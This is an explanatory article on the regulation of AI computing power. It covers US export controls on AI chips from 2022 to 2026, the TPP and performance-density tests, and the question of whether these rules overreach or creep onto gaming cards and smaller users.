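# Overreach and Scope Creep in the Regulation of Computing Power

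## What compute rules regulate, and what overreach means

In AI policy, compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Since 2022, governments have begun to regulate it. Some rules limit who may buy the fastest AI chips or rent time on them. Others would track the chips after sale, or impose duties on companies that use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. Policymakers mostly aim these rules at large targets, such as China's armed forces or the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Critics argue that the rules affect, or will come to affect, much smaller users, such as people who play video games, firms that rent servers and programmers working alone.

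Governments regulate AI through chips because chips are the ingredient they can most easily control. AI systems also need data and algorithms, but these can be copied and shared at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits. Compute also matters a great deal to how well an AI system performs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*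 (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the amount used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

Of the four kinds of rule described here, export licenses came first. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required a license to send the fastest AI chips to China. It later extended the requirement to many other countries.

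Cloud-customer checks require a company that rents out chips to learn who its customers are and who owns them. A November 2026 BIS rule extended these checks to data centers abroad. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will give a company from China, or from another country under a US arms embargo, remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS also expects the supplier to keep records of how the data center vets its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

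Chip tracking means checking where a chip is after the sale. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry of AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the parallel processors used for both graphics and AI.

The remaining kind of rule imposes a duty once a training run passes a compute threshold. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reporting above 10^26 operations, more than any model had used at the time. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Three or four systems had passed that threshold when Heim and colleagues counted them in March 2024.

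### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training threshold counts the total FLOP of a whole run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centers, has a published peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the 30% utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume, a company would need about 39,000 of them to finish in 100 days.

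Export rules need a measure of the chip itself. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, and the formula stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Datasheets normally count both already, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. For the H100:

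TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

or about 16,000. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that trade precision for speed on one scale with the rest: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. That number matters, because 4,800 is the TPP at which a chip falls under the strictest category of the 2023 rule whatever its size. The H100 has more than three times as much. BIS takes the theoretical maximum, at whichever bit length gives the highest score, and ignores speed claims that depend on skipping the zeros in a calculation.

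Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, counting only logic dies made with the non-planar transistors used in advanced processes. Without this measure, a manufacturer could stay under the 4,800 TPP threshold by selling smaller chips, and customers could buy more of them. The strictest category therefore also includes any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its counted area is 270 square millimeters or less.

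Regulators have begun to add up TPP across whole buildings. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million "aggregate TPP", equal to about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. TechCrunch, whose figures The Vanguard USA repeats, rounds that to 750.

### The objection, and the number that defenders start from

The objection to compute rules takes three forms, and different people press each.

One worry is that hardware rules meant for AI will also catch general-purpose products. A member of Congress made this complaint about the October 2022 rule on behalf of a constituent, who thought it overly broad and feared that it would shut basic American products out of foreign markets. According to BIS's summary of the letter, the member wanted regulations that "do not extend beyond their intended national security objectives". BIS replied that it meant the controls to be as focused as possible. In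 the 2023 revision, it also replaced a control on every item that contained an advanced chip with a list of named categories, so the complaint had some merit and some effect.

The overreach complaint about cloud computing comes mostly from lawyers who advise technology companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS appears to be claiming new authority over providing customers with access to computing power, in addition to its authority over chip exports. The title of Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) conveys how the change looks to a company that rents out servers.

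The third worry is about ordinary developers. On this, Sastry and colleagues cite two critics, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who warn of dangers to civil liberties and the risks of central control over computation. They also cite Thierer on the economic cost of burdening a technology that grew because nobody had to ask permission to use it. They then describe, in their own words, a skeptic's argument that a threshold for customer checks that looks high today may end up covering "a sizable portion of the AI industry" as everyone's use of compute grows.

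Defenders of compute rules first point out how few chips are at issue. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 high-end data center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips (those made on processes of 7 nanometers or finer) and about 1 in 400,000, or 0.00026%, of all chips produced. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with co-authors on the paper, says the paper is about data centers the size of football fields, not the GPU in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster. Sastry and colleagues also say that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. But their footnote prices a run of only 2 × 10^25, so on the same assumptions the larger run would cost about $500 million.

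The share is a fair answer to the charge that compute rules regulate computers in general, but a weaker one than it looks. It dates from 2022, and Heim and colleagues report that Nvidia's data center revenue quintupled in about a year soon afterwards, so the present share must be higher. This hardly matters for the 1 in 400,000, since a hundredfold rise would still leave 1 in 4,000. But that figure is so small largely because its denominator includes every cheap controller in every appliance. The "less than 1%" of high-end chips is the more useful comparison and the one more likely to change.

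The share also reflects the authors' view of which chips rules should cover, and a legal text may draw the line elsewhere. BIS's formula is based on a chip's speed, regardless of who uses it. The 2023 rule leaves out chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, but only below a TPP of 4,800. Above that line a gaming card is a controlled item, though its exporter may qualify for a license exception. Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to tell apart, and their leading guardrail is to exclude small-scale and non-AI compute from such rules. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. In a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that the suspicion this invites "is healthy".

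### How a rule comes to cover more

Overreach and scope creep are different things, though critics use the terms almost interchangeably. A rule overreaches when it covers more than its stated purpose or legal authority justifies. It can do so from its first day, as the member of Congress alleged. Scope creep is the gradual spread of a rule to people, products or purposes that it did not first cover. That spread may be justified, for instance when a danger turns up where nobody had looked for it, so showing that a rule has spread does not show that it has gone too far.

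A rule can spread in four ways. The plainest is extension, where the agency or legislature rewrites the text. BIS did this in October 2023, when it amended the previous year's rule to "expand the scope." The amendment covered less capable chips and extended the license requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also introduced an exemption for chips in consumer applications, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) notes, so a single amendment can both widen and narrow a rule. Extension is the easiest of the four to contest because it happens in public, but the chance to contest it may come late. BIS issued the 2023 amendment as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on November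 17, and the comment period ran until December 18. BIS defends this practice by arguing that a long delay gives buyers in China time to stockpile.

A rule can also expand through drift, when technology passes a threshold that hasn't changed. Heim and colleagues estimate that the compute behind notable models doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer who trains with 10^24 FLOP today will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 20 months. Export lists show the effects of the same process. One category that BIS reprinted in 2023 covers microprocessors with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, which personal computers passed decades ago. Its license requirements are light, so it does little harm, but an outdated threshold that triggered heavy duties would do more. Drift can also weaken a rule, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and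 dangerous models may come to fall below a fixed threshold.

In reinterpretation, an agency reads a rule in a new way although neither the text nor the technology has changed. BIS's 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Companies took this to mean purchases. In November 2026 BIS took the position that the words had covered renting from the start, which would mean that years of cloud business with Chinese customers had been unlawful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts this with some disbelief. The agency's earlier conduct fits poorly with its new position. WilmerHale quotes BIS's past advice that providing computational capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations, and points out that BIS had lobbied for a bill giving it power over remote access. BIS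 could answer that it licenses the export of the chip and that the old advice concerned only the service.

An agency may also just confirm what a text already meant. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that the 2023 license requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats this as clearing up an ambiguity left by the rollback of another rule. A confirmation and a reinterpretation look the same on paper, so telling them apart requires knowing what the agency and the people it regulates previously took the text to mean.

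The last way is reuse, where officials use rules built for one purpose to serve another. A possible case is BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China. It loosened controls on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, by moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). BIS built the licensing system to keep chips out of China, but some of the rule's conditions protect American buyers' supply and have little to do with Chinese weapons. Making the chips for China must not divert foundry capacity from chips for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States.

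### Closing a loophole and adding a purpose

Whether expanding a rule counts against it depends largely on whether the expansion serves the rule's original purpose. BIS said in 2022 that its controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. A Chinese customer can train the same model on a chip in a Malaysian data center as on one in Shenzhen. If Chinese customers can still rent chips abroad, the ban on buying them achieves much less, so the remote-access rule of November 2026 closes a loophole. BIS (2026) also says the aim is to stop circumvention of existing restrictions, and the agency calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's text.

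People can accept all of this and still object. A rule that closes a loophole can cover thousands of firms that the first version left alone, and this one covers data center operators far from both Washington and Beijing. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold must get a license within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A rule can also serve its purpose and still exceed the agency's legal authority, a possibility WilmerHale raises.

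The supply conditions of January 2026 look more like a new purpose, because how long an American company waits for its chips has no bearing on what the Chinese army can do with the chips it gets. BIS would dispute this, since it justified the January rule by the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, and the export control statute of 2018 does treat American technological leadership as a matter of national security. But if the original purpose is read that broadly, nearly any addition to the chip rules would serve it, and the distinction between original and new purposes would be useless. It is more useful to judge a rule against the narrower aim that the agency announced when it first imposed the control.

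## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

BIS first required export licenses for AI chips in October 2022. It wanted to limit China's supply of advanced computing, which it said China was using to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since then, and until early 2025 nearly every revision widened them. After that, the government began to withdraw, suspend or relax some of the additions.

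### October 2022: speed and links

The first rule required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Traffic between a chip and its own working memory did not count toward the 600-gigabyte threshold.

The second condition was included because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. A fast chip with slow links is much less useful in a large cluster. The two thresholds closely match Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and has links that carry 600 gigabytes per second.

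Although the rule's purpose was military, the license requirement applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In the part of the rule on chip-making, BIS explained that China's government works to remove barriers between civilian and defense industry, which makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons. BIS also asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted, so exporters could see from the start that the agency might widen the rule.

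Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, with slower links. The rule covered only chips that met both its conditions, on computing speed and link speed, so a chip with links below 600 gigabytes per second needed no license under it, however fast it calculated. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 kept the H100's speed at 16 bits, more than three times the TPP threshold. Nvidia was following the text of the rule, and its Chinese customers lost some efficiency in large clusters but no speed on individual chips.

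### October 2023: density, and more countries

Within a year, BIS had concluded that some chips its controls did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled chips. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on data transfer rates between chips, as Baker McKenzie notes, and kept the one on processing speed. Nvidia's A800 and H800 then needed an export license, like the chips they were based on.

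BIS also added performance density, so that buyers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller chips. It created a lower category for chips that it thought a buyer with enough money could still use for large-scale training. A data center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a counted area of 600 square millimeters, for example, has a density of 5 and falls into the lower category. Its maker can ship it to China under a license exception, after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. The same exception covers the fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

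BIS had also read reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, so it extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to the 43 countries mentioned earlier. For most of these countries, BIS presumed that it would approve an application unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters shipping to local firms in those countries therefore had to apply for a license but could expect to get one.

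One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other companies would either break it without knowing or "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales to be safe. Another put the number of affected components and other items in the tens of millions. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to follow but simplified the calculation anyway. Over-compliance matters for any argument about overreach because it means a rule can stop sales that it does not forbid, and license statistics don't include those lost sales.

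In the 2023 rule, BIS also asked cloud companies for comments on extending the controls to include know-your-customer duties, which its remote-access rule addressed three years later.

### 2024: memory and equipment

BIS updated the controls in April, October and December 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The December update mattered most. Rules on finished chips had by then given Chinese firms a strong reason to make their own, and the update restricted two things they needed that China found hard to produce. One was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The other was equipment for making advanced chips, which BIS had controlled since 2022 and now controlled more tightly.

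The test for memory resembles performance density. BIS divides a stack's bandwidth by its area and requires a license above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Before this rule, the AI chip controls did not cover memory stacks sold separately, and the 2022 formula excluded memory traffic. The rule also applied to memory that foreign firms make with American technology. Much of the burden fell on firms in South Korea, a US ally, because they produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

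### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a much larger change, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Earlier restrictions had depended on a chip's speed and whether it was going to a listed country. The new ones also depended on the number of chips going to each country.

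The rule sorted countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 allies, among them Japan, France and the United Kingdom, that could go on buying without caps. Adversaries such as China and Russia could buy nothing. About 120 countries in between would face a cap on how many advanced chips they could import. This middle group included close US partners such as Switzerland, Poland and Israel, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). BIS meant to close the route to China through third countries. Caps limit how many chips could leak from any one country, even where officials cannot find the smugglers.

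WilmerHale reports that a company could export more than 24 million TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, without a license as a low-volume order. A university or a young company would rarely need that many.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without needing the chips that trained it. BIS required a license to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights, in line with the general exclusion of published information from the export regulations.

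BIS issued a companion rule on due diligence in chip manufacturing the same week. Factories that make advanced logic chips must presume that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approved or authorized status or the factory can show otherwise. This rule attracted far less attention than the rule it accompanied and lasted longer. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

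### Nvidia and Oracle object

Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, attacked the plan before BIS had published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2024) compared it with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip that gave officials a way to read the traffic it encrypted. He predicted that the plan would hand most of the world's advanced AI business to China and put the American lead in cloud computing at risk. After seeing more of the proposal, Glueck (2025) called it "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*.

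Nvidia began its own statement, which TechPowerUp (2025) reprinted, by arguing that the federal government had for decades refrained from dictating the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers. This is only partly true, because the United States limited exports of fast computers throughout the 1990s. Nvidia also accused the administration of restricting "mainstream computing applications". Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review.

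The complaint about the rule's breadth is stronger than the complaint about its effect on mainstream computing. The license requirement applied to the top category of data center chips, and the exemption limit of more than 1,500 H100s per order left most ordinary uses alone. But someone could accept the 2022 rule because it concerned China's armed forces and still object to a quota for Switzerland. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank that does not sell chips, similarly observes that a simple line around China and a few other countries had become a framework governing how many chips a country may import, where they may go and how their owners must secure them.

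Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, and it had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle, according to Fortune (2025). Their financial interest is a reason to check their predictions, but not to dismiss them. The main prediction was that China would take over the markets that American firms could no longer serve. Breaking Defense (2025) offers a precedent in drones, where US export limits arguably helped Chinese manufacturers sell worldwide. But Chinese firms would have needed enough good AI chips to export, and the controls on memory and equipment were meant to prevent that. The caps never took effect, so the prediction was never tested.

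Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the rule would protect against national security risks without stifling innovation, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The White House added an economic argument, saying that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run on "American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*. Neither reply addresses Nvidia's point about secrecy.

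### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, so compliance was due on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, signaled that it would rescind the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. Some lawyers expected narrower controls to follow. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a move from broad licensing toward risk-based controls, and notes that BIS issued new guidance on diversion at the same time.

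The formal rescission took another eighteen months and came with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Until then, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and only an instruction to officials prevented its enforcement. Its worldwide requirement had replaced a narrower one based on the 2023 list of countries, so when BIS stopped enforcing it, exporters could not be sure which parts of the older requirement still applied. The November 2026 rule had to restore the list, and it added five countries.

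### September 2025: the Affiliates Rule

The Trump administration then wrote its own broad rule, the Affiliates Rule. BIS's Entity List names foreign organizations, including many Chinese supercomputing centers and chip firms, to which nobody may ship controlled goods without a license. A listed firm could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, any foreign company that listed firms own by half or more faces the same restrictions as its owners (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2025).

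The rule adds together the stakes of listed firms, so a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another is covered, although neither controls it alone. Where the combined stake is below half, BIS told exporters to treat a significant listed shareholder as a warning sign and to investigate further. The US Treasury has long used the same 50% test for financial sanctions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, presented the rule as a way to close loopholes.

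The rule affected much more than AI. The Entity List and the related military list cover many kinds of goods, so a supplier of laboratory instruments had to check who owned its customers, just as a chip company did. BIS did not individually notify the companies that the rule newly covered, so exporters had to work out ownership themselves, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025 and lasted six weeks. On October 9, China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year and China agreed to suspend its rare-earth controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). ArentFox Schiff (2025)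 notes that the Treasury Secretary, not the agency that wrote the rule, announced the suspension, in a television interview.

BIS wrote the suspension so that the rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains. After the two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend their truce, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and postponed considering public comments on the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

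### December 2025: the H200

Restrictions on chip sales to China loosened at about the same time. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips there again, starting with reduced models such as Nvidia's H20, if the government received 15% of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted more. After meeting the president and Republican senators in early December, he told reporters that Nvidia could not go on degrading the chips it sold to China, as it had with the A800 and H800, because "They won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*.

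Huang also argued that restrictions had not slowed China down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting and said he did not consider Huang an objective source. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wanted Huang to testify in public.

A few days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, at more than three times the threshold BIS has used since 2022, and has more and faster memory. BIS put the decision into legal form in its January 2026 rule, with the case-by-case review and supply conditions described earlier.

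US export controls on AI chips have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2025, BIS planned to limit how many advanced chips Poland could buy. A year later, it was ready to consider allowing sales of advanced chips to China.

### Which rounds closed a loophole

The table applies the test from the end of the previous section, which compares each round with the aim that BIS announced in 2022.

| Round | Gap or reason | New test or condition | Newly covered | What happened next | Loophole or new aim |
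|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China's military use of AI chips | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A100, H100 | BIS revised it in 2023 | Sets the aim |
| October 2023 | Slower links, smaller chips, foreign subsidiaries | TPP and performance density | A800, H800; 43 countries | Still the basis of the chip test | Loophole |
| December 2024 | China making its own AI chips | Memory bandwidth per area; more equipment | High-bandwidth memory | Part of the controls | Same aim, earlier in the supply chain |
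| January 2025, due diligence | Controlled chips made for unvetted designers | Presumption that an advanced chip is controlled | Chip factories' customers | BIS tightened it in 2026 | Loophole |
| January 2025, Diffusion Rule | Diversion through third countries | Caps by country; 10^26 operations for weights | About 120 countries; closed model weights | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in 2026 | Both |
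| September 2025, Affiliates Rule | Unlisted subsidiaries | Ownership of 50% or more | Affiliates of listed firms, for all controlled goods | In suspension until January 10, 2027 | Loophole |
| January 2026, H200 | Access to the Chinese market | TPP below 21,000, with supply conditions | Nothing; it relaxes review | BIS decides case by case | New aim |

The Diffusion Rule is the hardest to classify. Its controls on weights fit the original aim, since stealing a model would give China the result of a training run that the chip ban was meant to prevent. The caps partly fit that aim because they would have limited smuggling, but they would also have limited honest buyers in countries with no record of smuggling. The White House's remark about offshoring shows that officials also cared about where companies build their data centers. Building an American company's data center in Warsaw instead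 of Texas does not strengthen China's army, provided that the operator keeps Chinese military users out.

The Affiliates Rule took on a new purpose, trade bargaining, when the government suspended it. The government had described listed firms' unlisted subsidiaries as a danger to national security, and about a month later it agreed to stop restricting them in exchange for rare earths. The trade may have been a good one, because American manufacturers, including arms makers, need those metals. But the rule's return now depends on trade talks as well as on how listed firms behave.

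The H200 decision departs furthest from the aim of the 2022 controls. Its defenders can at least argue on security grounds that China is easier to influence if it depends on Nvidia than if it has its own chip industry. The 25% share needs a different justification, because the payment doesn't change what a buyer can do with the chip.

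## Gaming cards and lower-end chips under the export controls

The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, has been a controlled item since November 2023. Yet BIS is now willing to consider sales to China of the H200, which calculates three times as fast. BIS did not write its chip rules to restrict video gaming, so the RTX 4090 is a good test of the complaint that compute rules spread to ordinary hardware.

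### How the RTX 4090 came under the rule

Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in October 2022, the month of the first controls. The card exceeded the performance threshold of 4,800, but the rule covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia had left the connector for such links off its new gaming cards, so the RTX 4090 needed no license. A year later BIS dropped the condition on links, and the card's speed alone was enough to require a license.

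Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the card's peak speed as 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

TPP = 660 × 8 = 5,280

That is 10% over the line. The speed on 16-bit numbers is half as high and gives the same score.

BIS had dropped the condition on links between chips because of the A800 and H800, but the simpler test also covered gaming cards. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the new controls applied to "high-performing gaming chips and lower-performing datacenter chips" as well as the chips that companies need for frontier training.

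### "Designed or marketed for use in data centers"

BIS had foreseen some of this and set different rules for data center chips and other chips. A chip designed or marketed for use in data centers falls under the controls if it meets either the speed test or the density test. For any other chip, only the speed test counts. A gaming card that scores below 4,800 on the speed test therefore stays outside the AI chip controls however dense it is, while one at 4,800 or above is covered. Baker McKenzie was correctly describing the first group when it wrote that the rule excluded certain high-end gaming chips, as was CSET the second when it wrote that the rule covered high-performing ones.

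Under the export controls, a chip counts as a consumer product only if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* described the rule as covering products "designed and marketed" for data centers. If BIS had written "and" instead of "or", Nvidia could have exempted a data center chip by advertising it to gamers.

The test still depends more on the product than on the chip inside it. Nvidia uses the same chip design, the AD104, in the L4, a data center card, and in the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The gaming card is faster, but only the L4 needs a license for export to China. Nvidia also forbids using its gaming-card drivers in data centers, which makes it easier for the company to show that it does not market the cards for data center use.

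Gaming cards above the control threshold can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It covers controlled chips and products that contain them, except data center items in the strictest category, according to *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS later created a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for buyers in other countries subject to the license requirement. Unlike NAC, ACA does not require the exporter to notify BIS, according to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*.

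Even Nvidia's investors had trouble following what the October 2023 rule meant for the RTX 4090. Shortly after BIS announced it, Nvidia listed the card among the products that would face new license requirements, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the part of the rule covering data center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more would apply at once instead of in November. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected. The RTX 4090 was not on this second list, and Overclock3D concluded in an article titled *RTX 4090 Unbanned* that the card was no longer banned.

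That conclusion was wrong, because the October notice moved up the date only for data center products. The RTX 4090 kept its original date of November 17. Early that month, *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban* (Law, 2023) described a reported effort to get a last batch of cards into China before the deadline. The hardware journalist Jarred Walton wrote of the "resulting chaos" once the restriction took effect.

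Despite the exception, Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China through its normal channels and prepared a slower version. An exporter using NAC must give notice of a sale and wait, and BIS can refuse. This procedure is workable for a few large server orders but poorly suited to cards that shops sell singly to gamers. The exception may have worked better than it appears, but outsiders cannot check. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for fuller licensing data, BIS replied that a statute generally requires it to withhold such information unless disclosure is in the national interest.

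### Cards cut to fit

Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market at the end of 2023. It has 14,592 processing cores against 16,384 in the RTX 4090, or 89% as many, and the same peak clock speed. Its score is therefore about

TPP = 5,280 × 0.89 ≈ 4,700

which puts it about 100 points under the line. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that it can go to China without a license.

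The export controls don't cover the RTX 4090D because it is slower than the RTX 4090 and is not a data center card. It has the same chip as the RTX 4090, with an area of about 609 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 7.7. A data center card with the same speed and density would fall in the strictest category, since 7.7 is well over the density limit of 5.92.

Buyers in China lost about a tenth of the card's peak speed, which only slightly hindered gamers and anyone buying the cards for AI.

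Nvidia took the same approach more skillfully with its next generation of cards. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. For China, Nvidia sold the RTX 5090D, which has the same number of cores but runs AI calculations about 29% slower, for a TPP of about 4,750. The cut mostly affected the kind of work that concerned BIS, and people who only played games lost little. In August 2025, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version that has less memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, down from 1,792. Nvidia probably chose the new bandwidth because it is just below a limit of 1,400 that had appeared in US licensing demands that spring.

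For now the speed test affects only the top card of each generation. Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card rose from a TPP of about 3,100 (the RTX 4080) to about 3,600 (the RTX 5080). If its TPP rises another 16% per generation, it will reach the 4,800 threshold in two more. A rule that BIS wrote with data centers in mind would then cover cards that many more people buy.

### Inference cards and the H20

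The L40S, a lower-end Nvidia data center chip with a TPP of about 5,860, was exempt under the 2022 rule because, like the RTX 4090, it lacked fast links to other chips. It came under the controls when BIS dropped the fast-link condition.

The export controls cover the L4 only because of the density test. Nvidia sells this small card mainly for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Its TPP is about 1,940, less than half the speed threshold. But its chip measures about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.6 and puts it in the strictest category with the H100.

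BIS had a real gap to close, since eight L4s offer about as much peak speed as one H100. But the L4 has no fast links between chips, so a cluster of thousands would train a large model badly. The control makes more sense if its aim includes limiting how much inference China can run. That aim fits the surveillance concern BIS announced in 2022, since a surveillance system has to run its models continuously. But it extends well past the frontier training that defenders of compute rules usually emphasize.

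Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under all of these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just short of the 2,400 at which the lower category of the 2023 rule can begin. Its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2 for slower chips. But Nvidia did not cut the memory, which the H20 reads at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100 does. Inference on large language models often depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculating speed, so the H20 was much better for this work than its score suggests.

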